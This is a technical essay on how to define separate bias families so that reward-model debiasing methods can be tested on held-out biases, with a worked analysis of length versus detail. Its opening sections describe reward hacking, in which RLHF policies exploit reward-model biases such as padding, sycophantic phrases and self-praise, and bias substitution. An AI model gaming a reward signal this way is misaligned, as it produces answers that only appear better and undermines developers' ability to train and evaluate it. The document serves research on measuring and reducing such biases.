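# Defining Distinct Bias Families for Held-Out Evaluation of Reward Models

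## What a held-out bias test is meant to show

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model that already writes fluent text learns to write the kind of answer people prefer. RLHF produces too many answers for people to grade, so the reward model grades them instead. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of the next word.

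The raw material is a large set of comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. To turn these choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

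Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73 percent, a gap of 2 means 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected.

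This loss doesn't depend on why an answer was chosen, so a reward model can lower it by using any feature that is more common among chosen answers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80 percent of the preferred answers were the longer ones, a reward model could reach 80 percent accuracy by counting words. In the 700,000 comparisons they trained on, the chosen answer was the longer one about 60 percent of the time.

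The damage comes at the next step. Developers adjust the language model, which this literature calls the policy, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

the average score of its answers minus a penalty for drifting away from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ it started as. (A cheaper alternative, best-of-N, has the policy write N answers and keeps the one with the top score.) Both procedures are searches for high scores, and if padding raises the score more easily than a better argument does, the search will turn up padding. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with biases whose presence was known beforehand, among them a bias toward certain wordings and one toward self-praise. From some point in training on, the biased score kept climbing while the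 clean score stalled or fell. The usual name for this is reward hacking. In two other settings no hacking appeared, perhaps because the policy so rarely produced the behavior in question that training had nothing to amplify.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an attempt to list exploits and train them away. The experimenters collected the behaviors that a policy had exploited, trained a new reward model on examples of them, and optimized against the new model. Quality, as measured by the benchmark MindEval, again rose and then declined while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were different from the first set. This is bias substitution, in which removing one bias moves the optimized model toward another. Although this is a single experiment, it explains why a method that deals with unlisted biases would be appealing.

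### The claim about unnamed biases

A bias of a reward model is a systematic change in score that some feature causes without making the answer better. A spurious feature is, informally, one that correlates with preferred answers in the training data but is not what makes them good. A spurious feature doesn't always cause a bias, because the reward model's scores may not depend on it. A bias family is a group of biases that an evaluator treats as one kind when deciding what to train against and what to withhold. Evaluators use a withheld family only to test a method, not to train or tune it.

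Published lists offer many candidate biases, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) alone covers 12 types. Testing by family matters because an average can hide a severe weakness on one kind of bias. In *HARVE* (2026), each of eight open reward models scored the sound answer above the doctored one in 68 to 84 percent of pairs on average. In the category where the doctored answer had its cautious qualifiers removed, one of those models did so in only 21 percent of pairs.

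Three methods show how researchers have gone about protecting a reward model against many biases at once, and how thin the testing has been.

In RRM (robust reward model), Liu and colleagues split whatever drives a preference into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that depends only on the two answers, such as length, bold type or a stock phrase, which they call the artifact. They then pair prompts with answers written for other prompts. An answer written for the prompt beats one that was not, and two answers written for other prompts tie. Long or heavily formatted answers then lose about as often as they win, and nobody has to identify the artifact involved. Agreement with the user's opinion depends on the prompt, so this definition does not count it as an artifact. On RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, the score rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Only two specific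 biases were tested. One was length, where answers picked from 64 candidates shrank from an average of 2,992 characters to 1,770. The other was a prefix, "Sure, here is the response:", planted in a tenth of the chosen answers. An outside study, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), applied a version of the RRM procedure to five existing reward models and found mean gains of 4.2 to 4.8 points on three bias benchmarks, though one model lost 1.8 points on one of them. Those gains are averaged over different biases, so they don't show which kinds changed.

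Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, propose a statistical method called causal reward modeling. Their ideal is counterfactual invariance, which means that an answer would get the same score if a spurious feature $Z$ changed and everything that does not depend on $Z$ stayed the same. Testing this directly would require, for example, a matching 50-word version of a 100-word answer, which is very hard to write. They settle for a weaker condition, that scores should be statistically independent of $Z$. They sort answers into bins by $Z$ and add a penalty to the loss, the maximum mean discrepancy, which grows as the score distributions of different bins move apart. They tested the method on sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), length, "concept" bias (a review that mentions food counts as positive because the positive reviews in training mentioned food) and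 discrimination between demographic groups. Some of the effects were large. When they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80 percent of chosen answers, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93 percent of test prompts. The better variant of the penalty cut this to 20 percent. But $Z$ has to be specified each time, an objection that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also raise in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. The four results show that the method works on a range of named biases, but they are not evidence about how it handles a bias that nobody specified.

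*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that specifies what makes an answer good instead of listing the spurious features to ignore. A large language model lists the qualities that matter for a given prompt, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites good answers to be worse on one of them and bad answers to be better. Pairs of original and rewritten answers train the reward model to respond to these qualities. The same pairs, attached to an unrelated prompt and labeled as ties, train it to ignore other features, including those that change along with a quality, as length does with clarity. A theorem shows that, under idealized conditions, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. One of those conditions is that changing a quality does not change any spurious feature, which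 length and clarity violate.

Crome also comes closest to a held-out test. Srivastava and colleagues ran it on 23 input alterations from a benchmark called reWordBench, including paraphrase, odd punctuation and irrelevant text, none of which training had explicitly targeted. It came out ahead on 21, with a large loss on one that appends code. This is decent evidence of robustness to noise, but weaker evidence about biases such as flattery or false confidence, which most of these alterations do not involve. The claim that the synthetic pairs require no knowledge of spurious factors has also narrowed a little. In 2025 it covered the whole set, but the ICLR conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* makes it only for the tie pairs.

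CausalRM, a newer method from Yang, Yang and colleagues, is also trained without any named spurious variables. They tested it on length bias and on what they call sycophantic bias, which they represented with the prefix "Sure, here is the response:". Liu and colleagues had planted the same string to represent a different bias, as an example of a stock phrase with no connection to the prompt.

### One score, two readings

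Suppose a developer trains a reward model not to favor longer answers, using pairs in which the longer answer is no better. The developer then tests it on "excess detail", using pairs in which one answer includes facts the user doesn't need. Before training, the reward model scored the answer with unneeded facts higher in 70 percent of pairs. After training, it does so in 55 percent.

Two evaluators disagree about whether excess detail is a new bias. The first says it is, because detail is a matter of content and the training data never mentioned it, and concludes that the method reduced a bias nobody named. The second notices that in the test pairs, the overly detailed answers are also longer, by 60 words on average. Since the reward model has learned to discount length, this evaluator attributes the improvement to that trained correction and considers excess detail a relabeled variant.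 A relabeled variant is a withheld bias that differs from a trained one in name but depends on the same feature or on the same learned response to it.

Both evaluators accept the figure of 55 percent, so a larger sample would not resolve their disagreement. They would disagree just as much about a null result. If the rate had stayed at 70 percent, the first evaluator would conclude that the method does not generalize, and the second would conclude that it had failed at the one thing it was trained to do.

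Something similar has already happened with LLM judges, which are language models that developers prompt to choose between answers. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to detect biased verdicts and send them back for revision. They trained it on four biases: verbosity, position (favoring an answer for its place in the order), bandwagon (favoring what a majority supposedly thinks) and sentiment. They reported that it generalized strongly across biases. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) then tested the detector with three judges on three biases they describe as novel (authority, confidence and formatting). The detector reduced accuracy in five of nine cases, and they concluded that it does not generalize reliably.

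The five losses were in formatting, which got worse with all three judges, and confidence, which got worse with two and did not change with the third. Some of these losses are small, and one is a single point on 500 examples. Authority improved with all three judges, in one case from 51 to 62 percent. The authority test adds invented citations and institutions to wrong answers, and the bandwagon training examples included the claim that 90 percent of people preferred the wrong answer, so both appeal to somebody else's endorsement. The citations probably also lengthen the wrong answers, and verbosity was another trained bias. An evaluator who treats authority as a form of bandwagon will exclude the three gains and find no transfer, while one who treats it as new will find transfer to one family in three. Neither team measured how far the three biases are from the trained ones, so only their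 names support treating them as new.

The problem in all these cases is entangled features, which usually change together in real text. Three pairs are especially troublesome for reward models.

Length and detail are the clearest example of closely related features, since stating more facts takes more words. Formatting and organization are nearly as close. Formatting is the visible markup, such as headings, bullets and bold type, and organization is the order and grouping of the points. A heading is markup that also groups points, and the formatting test of Yin and colleagues added step headers and structured labels along with typeset equations. A simple script can measure length and formatting. Detail and organization take judgment to assess and often improve an answer, so only their excess or mere appearance is a bias.

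Confidence and sycophancy can also overlap, though they seem more distinct. Confidence concerns how firmly an answer states its claims and sycophancy concerns whose claims it supports, but replies that give in to the user tend not to hedge. "Yes, you are right." both agrees with the user and sounds certain, so a correction trained on that phrase could have taught a reward model to discount agreement, confidence, or only the phrase itself. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the user's tentative guess was correct, so the "sycophantic" reply was true.

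An evaluator therefore has to decide how finely to divide the biases before any score means much. The seven attributes that Liu, Miao and colleagues edit in BiasReducer list length separately from verbosity, and confidence separately from hedging. That division is sensible for making precise corrections, but it would be a poor choice of families for a held-out test. A method trained on length and tested on verbosity, or trained on confidence and tested on hedging, would largely be tested on the same bias it was trained on.

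Defining families too coarsely causes a different problem, because it leaves too few to hold out. The term "artifact" in RRM covers length, formatting and stock phrases, and an evaluator who treated all of these as one family would have almost nothing left to withhold. Merging each entangled pair is milder, but it leaves three families and so only three ways to train on two and test on the third. If a method passed two of these tests and failed one, the evaluator could not tell whether the method was unreliable or the family it failed on was harder.

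## How published lists divide the biases

Published lists are the obvious place to look for bias families. Five lists from 2024 to 2026 cover most of the biases that researchers test for. Researchers compiled them to catalog the weaknesses of automatic judges and had no need to ask whether one bias was independent enough of another to be worth holding out. They sorted the biases by quite different principles, so an evaluator who uses one of the lists also adopts its sorting principle.

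### What each list sorts by

The oldest list, in *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), is based on observed failures. Park and colleagues ran six off-the-shelf LLM judges on existing test sets and read the cases the judges got wrong. They guessed what had misled the judges, tested each guess on more examples, and kept it as a bias type if the pattern consistently made models do worse. Two of the six resulting types, length and concreteness (a preference for citations, figures and technical terms), concern the style of an answer. The other four are preferences for answers that respond to the wrong task. Empty reference bias is a preference for a summary of a text that the user forgot to attach. Content continuation bias is a preference for an answer that continues the user's text, and nested instruction bias is a preference for an answer to some question inside that text. Familiar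 knowledge bias is a preference for a well-known fact or idiom over what the prompt asked about. Park and colleagues treated position bias separately because it isn't a property of any particular answer.

*JUSTICE OR PREJUDICE?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM, a testing framework that sorts biases by manipulation. Each of its twelve types is paired with a change to what the judge sees or how it works, and in most cases a changed verdict reveals the bias. Adding an invented citation tests for authority bias, and attaching a famous model's name to an answer tests for what Ye and colleagues call compassion-fade. They also record separately whether each type involves the answer, the answer's meaning and the judge's instructions. Position, verbosity, authority, sentiment and compassion-fade match on all three. This classification is useful for planning experiments, but it gives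 no reason to expect that a judge that has learned to ignore citations will also ignore length.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, sort biases by features of the text. They chose five features common in language models' writing: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. They also asked people to judge the same pairs of answers as the reward models, which helps show whether a feature should count as a bias. Reward models chose the more structured version of an answer in 89.5 percent of pairs, but disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 percent. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half.

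JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, sorts mainly by where the irrelevant cue sits. Its twelve types fall into four categories:

- Superficial quality covers cues in the wording of an answer: length, authority, beauty (attractive formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness.
- Context covers cues around the answers. One is bandwagon and the other is superficial reflection, where the words "wait, wait, wait" between two answers make the later one look like a considered revision.
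- Presentation covers position.
- Diversity covers gender and race.

A reward model that scores one answer at a time does not compare answers side by side, so the benchmark leaves out the two context types and the position type when it tests reward models. The remaining nine types fall into only two of the four categories, and seven of them are in the very broad superficial quality category.

This benchmark also draws a line that the 2024 lists did not. For an instruction $I$ and two answers $R_1$ and $R_2$, it represents the judge's verdict as

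$$J = f\big(Q(I,R_1),\,Q(I,R_2),\,Z_1,\,Z_2,\,C\big),$$

where $Q$ is how well an answer does the task, $Z$ stands for its irrelevant attributes and $C$ for the surrounding context. In these terms a bias is a systematic effect of $Z$ or $C$ on the verdict with $Q$ held fixed. A judgment error is a wrong estimate of $Q$ itself, because the judge lacks the knowledge or the reasoning ability. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error of this kind. By this definition CALM's fallacy-oversight bias (missing a flaw in the reasoning) and OffsetBias's familiar knowledge bias are errors, and JudgeBiasBench excludes both.

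The distinction matters for a held-out test because if a method trained against length bias also does better on familiar knowledge, the reward model may just have become more competent, which shouldn't count as removing an unnamed bias. Bias and lack of competence can be hard to separate in practice, since a judge may overlook a mistake because the answer is fluent. JudgeBiasBench deals with this by counting only verdicts that were right before the cue was added.

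Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate the last list, in *BIASSCOPE*, starting with seven known biases that also appear in CALM. A "teacher" language model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to show one of these biases, and the judge under test picks an answer and explains its choice. When the choice is wrong, the judge explains it further, and the teacher uses that explanation to name the bias responsible. If the teacher classifies the bias as different from those already listed, it rewrites a separate test set to show the new bias. The bias joins the list if the judge's error rate rises by any amount. This produced between 14 and 48 biases, depending on the judge. BiasScope thus sorts biases by explanation, and treats two as distinct when a language model classifies their descriptions as different.

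### The lists side by side

The table lines up the types by what they seem to reward. The last column is a selection from BiasScope's much longer output.

| What seems to raise the score | OffsetBias | CALM | Bharadwaj and colleagues | JudgeBiasBench | BiasScope, starting list | BiasScope, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | Length | Verbosity | Length | Length | Length | Elaboration, explanation, educational |
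| Figures, specifics, technical terms | Concreteness | – | Jargon | Concreteness | – | Accuracy, specificity |
| Citations and expert sources | Concreteness | Authority | – | Authority | Authority | False authority |
| Broad, unspecific coverage | – | – | Vagueness | – | – | – |
| Markup and layout | – | – | Structure | Beauty | – | Formatting |
| Firm tone | – | – | – | Assertiveness | – | Overconfidence |
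| Agreement or praise | – | – | Sycophancy | Sycophancy | – | – |
| Emotional tone | – | Sentiment | – | Sentiment | Sentiment | Engagement, excitement |
| Social identity | – | Diversity | – | Gender, race | – | – |
| Order, labels or the judge's own setup | (Position, kept apart) | Position, compassion-fade, bandwagon, distraction, refinement-aware, self-enhancement, chain-of-thought | – | Position, bandwagon, superficial reflection | Position, compassion-fade, refinement-aware | – |
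| Mistakes the judge fails to notice | Empty reference, content continuation, nested instruction, familiar knowledge | Fallacy-oversight | – | – | Fallacy-oversight | Numerical, algorithm misidentification |

Length is the only bias that appears in every list. Sycophancy, one of the best-known faults of language models, is missing from both 2024 lists. An evaluator could therefore call sycophancy new if they took OffsetBias as the full set of biases, but not if they started from JudgeBiasBench.

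### Shared names and duplicate names

Psychologists met this problem early because they also had to measure things that nobody can observe directly. In 1904 Edward Thorndike warned against the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things differ because their names differ. The jangle fallacy is the greater danger in a held-out test because it makes a relabeled variant look like a new family. The jingle fallacy leads an evaluator to reject a family that is new, or to compare two results that concern different biases.

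Length is a case of jingle. CALM's example of verbosity pads a claim with "As we all know, in mathematics", which adds only words. Bharadwaj and colleagues also speak of redundant phrases, but their example adds facts and technical vocabulary too. It turns a short sentence on the benefits of exercise into a long one that mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol. Jargon would no longer count as a new bias for a reward model trained to mark down such answers.

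The word sycophancy covers even more. Bharadwaj and colleagues define it as excessive agreement with the user, but their sample answer praises an "insightful question" about the health benefits of exercise, which contains no opinion to agree with. The pairs they tested did involve opinions. JudgeBiasBench's definition includes both agreement and flattery, and its example is agreement with a false statement about decimals. The versions from Wang and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues, described earlier, also differ. Two methods that both reduce "sycophancy" may therefore have no effect in common.

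Concreteness means different things in different lists. Park and colleagues (2024) include citing authoritative sources in it. JudgeBiasBench (2026) limits it to figures, terminology and other specifics, and puts citations in a separate type called authority. If a developer trained on the 2024 version of concreteness and withheld the 2026 version of authority, the training would already have covered the withheld family, and the names would not reveal the overlap.

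The same three labels also illustrate jangle. Concreteness, authority and jargon are all biases toward signs of expertise, and a fabricated reference to a technical handbook would count as all three. An answer can cite a source in plain words or use technical terms without citing anyone, but an evaluator who treats the three as separate families still needs evidence that reward models respond to them separately.

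Beauty and structure are harder to tell apart because both are narrow measures of how an answer looks on the page. JudgeBiasBench illustrates beauty with a bold heading and bold figures, while structure in Bharadwaj and colleagues' list mostly means numbered or bulleted points. A bias toward answers with more paragraphs would be much the same, since lists and headings break a text into more blocks.

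Assertiveness and a bias against hedging are closer still, because JudgeBiasBench defines assertiveness as favoring confident answers over hedged ones. The two differ only in how a test edits the answer. A test for assertiveness might add "undoubtedly", while a test for a bias against hedging might delete "perhaps", as in *HARVE*. A reward model could respond to one edit and not the other, but that would show sensitivity to particular words rather than two distinct biases.

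Some seemingly distinct labels name opposite ends of one scale, such as concreteness bias, which favors specific claims, and vagueness bias, which favors unspecific ones. A correction that teaches a reward model to distrust specifics could make its preference for vague answers worse. Vagueness would then be a poor choice of unrelated family for testing a method trained on concreteness, because the training directly affects both.

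### How new are BiasScope's new biases?

BiasScope provides the best material for checking claims of novelty because Lai and colleagues published the starting list, the definitions and the prompt for deciding what counts as new. The teacher uses that prompt to decide whether a candidate is "identical or highly similar" to anything on the list in core concept, triggers, wording and several other respects. It receives names and definitions but no information about whether the two biases affect the judge in the same way.

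Lai and colleagues report separate results for each bias for one judge, Qwen3-8B, which got about 37 percent of the unaltered pairs wrong. The table gives the increase in that error rate after rewriting and a verdict based on the definitions.

| Bias called new | What the judge is supposed to favor | Rise in errors (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | More detailed and elaborate answers | 10.1 | Relabeled variant of length |
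| Educational | More educational and detailed answers | 10.1 | Relabeled variant of length |
| Accuracy | Answers that look precise, even wrongly | 9.7 | Not on the starting list, but close to concreteness |
| Educational value | Answers that teach, over concise ones | 9.0 | Relabeled variant of length, same as educational |
| Explanation | Answers with unneeded explanations | 8.4 | Relabeled variant of length |
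| Actionable information | Detailed steps over cautious advice | 5.2 | Same as action |
| Numerical | Wrong calculations | 4.2 | Judgment error |
| Formatting | Conventional formatting | 3.9 | Not on the starting list, but close to beauty and structure |
| Action | Specific advice over cautious guidance | 3.8 | Plausibly new |
| Moral licensing | Harmful help that comes with ethical caveats | 0.4 | Too small to count |

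The four variants of length are the clearest cases. Three of their definitions describe the favored answers as "verbose", and the fourth contrasts them with concise ones. "Educational" joined the list one round after "educational value", so the comparison with earlier entries failed to catch even a nearly identical name. Lai and colleagues' count of 14 biases for this judge also includes length itself, which was on the starting list.

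The threshold for inclusion was low. Moral licensing qualified with a 0.4-point rise in the error rate on 620 pairs, which is two or three extra mistakes. The error rate on the unaltered pairs changed by 0.5 points between rounds.

The error increases give some evidence that elaboration bias is more than length bias. Rewriting answers to be more elaborate raised errors by 10.1 points, while rewriting them to show length bias raised errors by 6.8. The judge may have been responding to detail as well as word count, but the definitions aren't enough to tell.

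Lai and colleagues tested whether length explains their results by cutting the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, using two other judges and the RewardBench pairs. The Llama judge's error rate had risen from 24.9 to 46.4 percent with the rewritten answers, and it fell to 27.9 percent after the cut. The Mistral judge's rate had risen from 34.7 to 54.7 percent, and it fell to 36.1 percent. Lai and colleagues emphasize that some effect remained and conclude that length is not the main cause. The figures fit the opposite conclusion at least as well, since shortening the answers removed 86 percent of the increase for Llama and 93 percent for Mistral. These percentages probably overstate the share due to length, because cutting an answer short can also remove the biased passage or make the answer look unfinished.

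Another run started from a list of five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, that did not include length bias. After one round, BiasScope reported length bias for all three judges. Each time, the definition matched word for word the worked example in the teacher's prompt for naming biases, despite an instruction not to reuse it. These three results are therefore weak evidence that BiasScope can discover length bias without a hint. The same run found authority bias for one judge and defined it in new wording, which suggests that the procedure can recover a known bias without a hint. It also reported "aesthetic bias" for two judges, but the term meant good formatting for one and dramatic, descriptive prose for the other.

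The longest list, for the small judge Qwen2.5-1.5B, includes both a simplification bias and a complexity bias, which implies that the judge prefers simpler explanations to complex ones and also the reverse. Each label may describe the mistakes that prompted it, but together they give no basis for predicting which answer the judge will prefer in the next pair. At least one candidate on the list, novelty bias, has no obvious relative on the other lists. It is a preference for unusual ideas over established ones that would serve as well. Another entry, overconfidence, is defined by the judge's confidence in its own knowledge, so it differs from assertiveness, which concerns the tone of the answer.

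### Campbell and Fiske's test

Reading definitions closely can reveal duplicate biases but can't prove that two biases are distinct. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test based on measurements. Because two personality traits might seem related only because the same questionnaire had measured both, they proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each and correlating every measurement with every other. They called the resulting table a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

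For reward models, the traits are biases and the subjects are the reward models themselves. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the strength of bias $A$ as measured by methods 1 and 2, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the same for bias $B$. Each correlation $r$ runs across a set of reward models. Treating $A$ as a bias of its own requires at least that

$$r(A_1,A_2) > 0,\qquad r(A_1,A_2) > r(A_1,B_2),\qquad r(A_1,A_2) > r(A_1,B_1).$$

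The first condition, from Campbell and Fiske, is that two measurements of the same bias agree substantially. Low agreement between $A_1$ and $A_2$ can be a sign of jingle, where two different things share one name. The second condition is that measurements of the same bias agree better than measurements of different biases by different methods. If they don't, $A$ and $B$ may be one bias under two names, which is jangle. The third is that measurements of the same bias by different methods agree better than measurements of different biases by the same method. If they don't, the scores mostly reflect how the tests were made. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the pattern of correlations among traits to be similar across methods.

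Published results show why the third condition matters: a high correlation within one benchmark doesn't establish a family. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* gives, for seven reward models, the share of correct verdicts that each type of cue overturned. Across these models, susceptibility to authority and susceptibility to concreteness have a rank correlation of 0.82. That alone doesn't justify merging the two, because beauty and assertiveness, which have little in common, correlate at 0.86. These correlations may partly reflect some reward models being more robust in general, since two of the seven, both from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, were the least susceptible on seven of the nine types. The method may also contribute, since the same language model rewrote the answers for all four of the types compared here. With only seven models, the exact correlations are imprecise, but they are enough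 to show the problem.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) provide the other kind of evidence in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, where they measure one bias in two ways. They tested reward models for gender bias with WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence about an occupation, and with StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text. The reward model ArmoRM-8B showed almost no gender bias on WinoGender, but on StereoSet it preferred the gender stereotype in about two thirds of pairs, the strongest preference among the five models they studied in depth. Across 16 reward models, the strengths of bias on the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.38, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero ($p = 0.15$).

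There are two plausible reasons for the disagreement. One is jingle, the use of the same name for different things. Preferring "he" to "she" is a different bias from associating women with particular roles, and a model can have either without the other. JudgeBiasBench uses "gender bias" in another sense, putting a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer. The other reason is that the test method itself affects the results. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the text, 9 to 32 percent of the individual WinoGender decisions changed, depending on the model, although the sentences and pronouns stayed the same.

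One bias measured by two methods correlated at 0.38, while different biases measured by one method correlated above 0.8, which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske warned about. These correlations come from different biases and different sets of models, so they do not form a proper multitrait-multimethod matrix. A proper matrix for authority and concreteness would need four measurements on the same reward models. For example, each bias could be tested once with rewritten answers and once with unedited answers that happen to differ in the relevant feature. If the models' authority bias on rewritten answers predicted their concreteness bias on unedited answers as well as it predicted their authority bias on unedited answers, an evaluator would have good reason to put both biases in the same family.

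## What theory says about separating correlated features

Campbell and Fiske's test needs many reward models, but a developer usually has only one and wants to know whether its score depends on detail or only on the length that comes with detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions precise enough to work this out theoretically.

### Features, relevance and reliance

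A feature map $\phi$ assigns a number, such as the answer's word count, to each pair of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. An evaluator chooses a list of features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ and a set of answers on which to measure them. Lamparth and colleagues call the distribution of those answers the audit distribution, and a benchmark is the usual example.

They require the features to be distinct on that distribution. Formally, the Gram matrix, with entries $G_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[\phi_i\phi_j]$, must be positive definite, which means that no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others. For two standardized features (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation $r$,

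$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det G = 1-r^2,$$

so the condition holds whenever $r$ lies strictly between −1 and 1. Word count and character count would pass even at a correlation of 0.99. The requirement therefore excludes exact duplicates, along with exact sums such as total words listed beside words in lists and words outside lists, and it sets no useful border between families.

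The more correlated two features are, the less precisely their separate effects can be estimated. If their correlation is $r$, the sampling variance of each estimate is proportional to $1/(1-r^2)$, which is 1.04 at $r=0.2$, 2.8 at $r=0.8$ and about 50 at $r=0.99$. Because this increase is smooth, it gives no threshold at which two features become one.

The next definition concerns quality. Let $R$ be the true quality of an answer. A feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if it adds nothing to a prediction of quality once the prompt and the other features are known:

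$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K]=\mathbb{E}[R \mid x,(\phi_j)_{j\neq i}].$$

Whether a feature is spurious or structurally relevant depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose that detail makes answers better and length contributes nothing further. Length is then spurious if the list includes detail. If the evaluator removes detail from the list, length becomes structurally relevant because it carries information about detail.

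The definition is meaningful only if almost every answer has a counterpart that differs in $\phi_i$ and matches it on every other feature. Lamparth and colleagues concede that this assumption is fragile, since a very short answer has little room for exclamation marks, bullets, headings or facts. They expect the assumption to hold better for features such as sycophancy and confidence, which are not counts of items in the text.

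The last definition describes the reward model. Write $s$ for its score, since $r$ here stands for a correlation. The linear reliance of the score on the features is

$$g = G^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi s],\qquad \Phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K)^\top,$$

which is the set of coefficients from a regression of the score on all the features at once. Each $g_i$ measures partial reliance, meaning how much the score depends on $\phi_i$ when the other listed features stay fixed. The standard correction in this framework subtracts $g_i\phi_i$ from the score. This brings the reliance on $\phi_i$ to zero and leaves the reliance on every other feature as it was.

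### Length and detail, worked through

Take length $L$ and detail $D$, both standardized, with correlation $r$, and a reward model that weights them equally:

$$s = 0.5L + 0.5D.$$

Assume that neither feature makes these answers better, so both weights are biases. A developer corrects for length and withholds detail as the test. Before the correction, the covariance of the score with detail is

$$\operatorname{cov}(s,D)=0.5r+0.5=0.5(1+r),$$

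or 0.90 when $r$ is 0.8 and 0.60 when $r$ is 0.2.

One way to correct for length is full removal, which subtracts everything in the score that length predicts. Length predicts detail with slope $r$, so the best linear prediction of the score from length is $0.5(1+r)L$. Subtracting it gives

$$s_{\text{full}} = 0.5L+0.5D-0.5(1+r)L = 0.5D-0.5rL,$$

$$\operatorname{cov}(s_{\text{full}},D)=0.5(1-r^2).$$

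The covariance with detail falls from 0.90 to 0.18 when $r$ is 0.8, and from 0.60 to 0.48 when $r$ is 0.2. As a share of the original covariance, the fall is

$$1-\frac{0.5(1-r^2)}{0.5(1+r)}=1-(1-r)=r.$$

The apparent gain on the withheld feature comes only from its correlation with the trained one. The weight on $D$ is still 0.5, so adding one standard deviation of detail to an answer without changing its length raises the score by 0.5, as it did before the correction.

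Full removal did change the weight on length, from 0.5 to $-0.5r$, which is −0.4 when $r$ is 0.8. The corrected score has no correlation with length across the test set, yet it is higher for the shorter of two equally detailed answers.

The standard correction subtracts only $0.5L$ and leaves $0.5D$. The score's covariance with detail is then 0.50 whatever the correlation, a fall of 44 percent when $r$ is 0.8 and 17 percent when $r$ is 0.2. Changing detail alone still moves the score by 0.5. The score keeps a covariance of $0.5r$ with length, even though length no longer affects it. An evaluator who checked the two corrections by correlating scores with length would therefore pass full removal and fail the standard correction, although only the standard correction stops length from affecting the score.

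The table also gives the share of pairs in which the answer with more of the withheld feature wins, which is the measure that held-out tests usually report. It assumes that the features are normally distributed and the pairs are drawn at random.

| $r$ | Score | Covariance with $L$ | Covariance with $D$ | More detailed answer wins | Effect of $L$ alone | Effect of $D$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
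| 0.8 | Original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | Full removal | 0 | 0.18 | 70% | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | Minus $0.5L$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | Original | 0.60 | 0.60 | 78% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | Full removal | 0 | 0.48 | 94% | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | Minus $0.5L$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

The win rate can rise or fall while the bias toward detail stays the same. Full removal lowers the win rate by 20 points when the features are closely related and raises it by 16 when they are not. Plain subtraction raises the win rate to 100 percent because it leaves only detail in the score.

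To test whether a method removed a withheld bias, an evaluator should therefore measure partial reliance, holding the trained feature fixed. A correction that acts only on length leaves the partial reliance on detail at 0.5, so if a method lowers that number, discounting length can't explain the drop.

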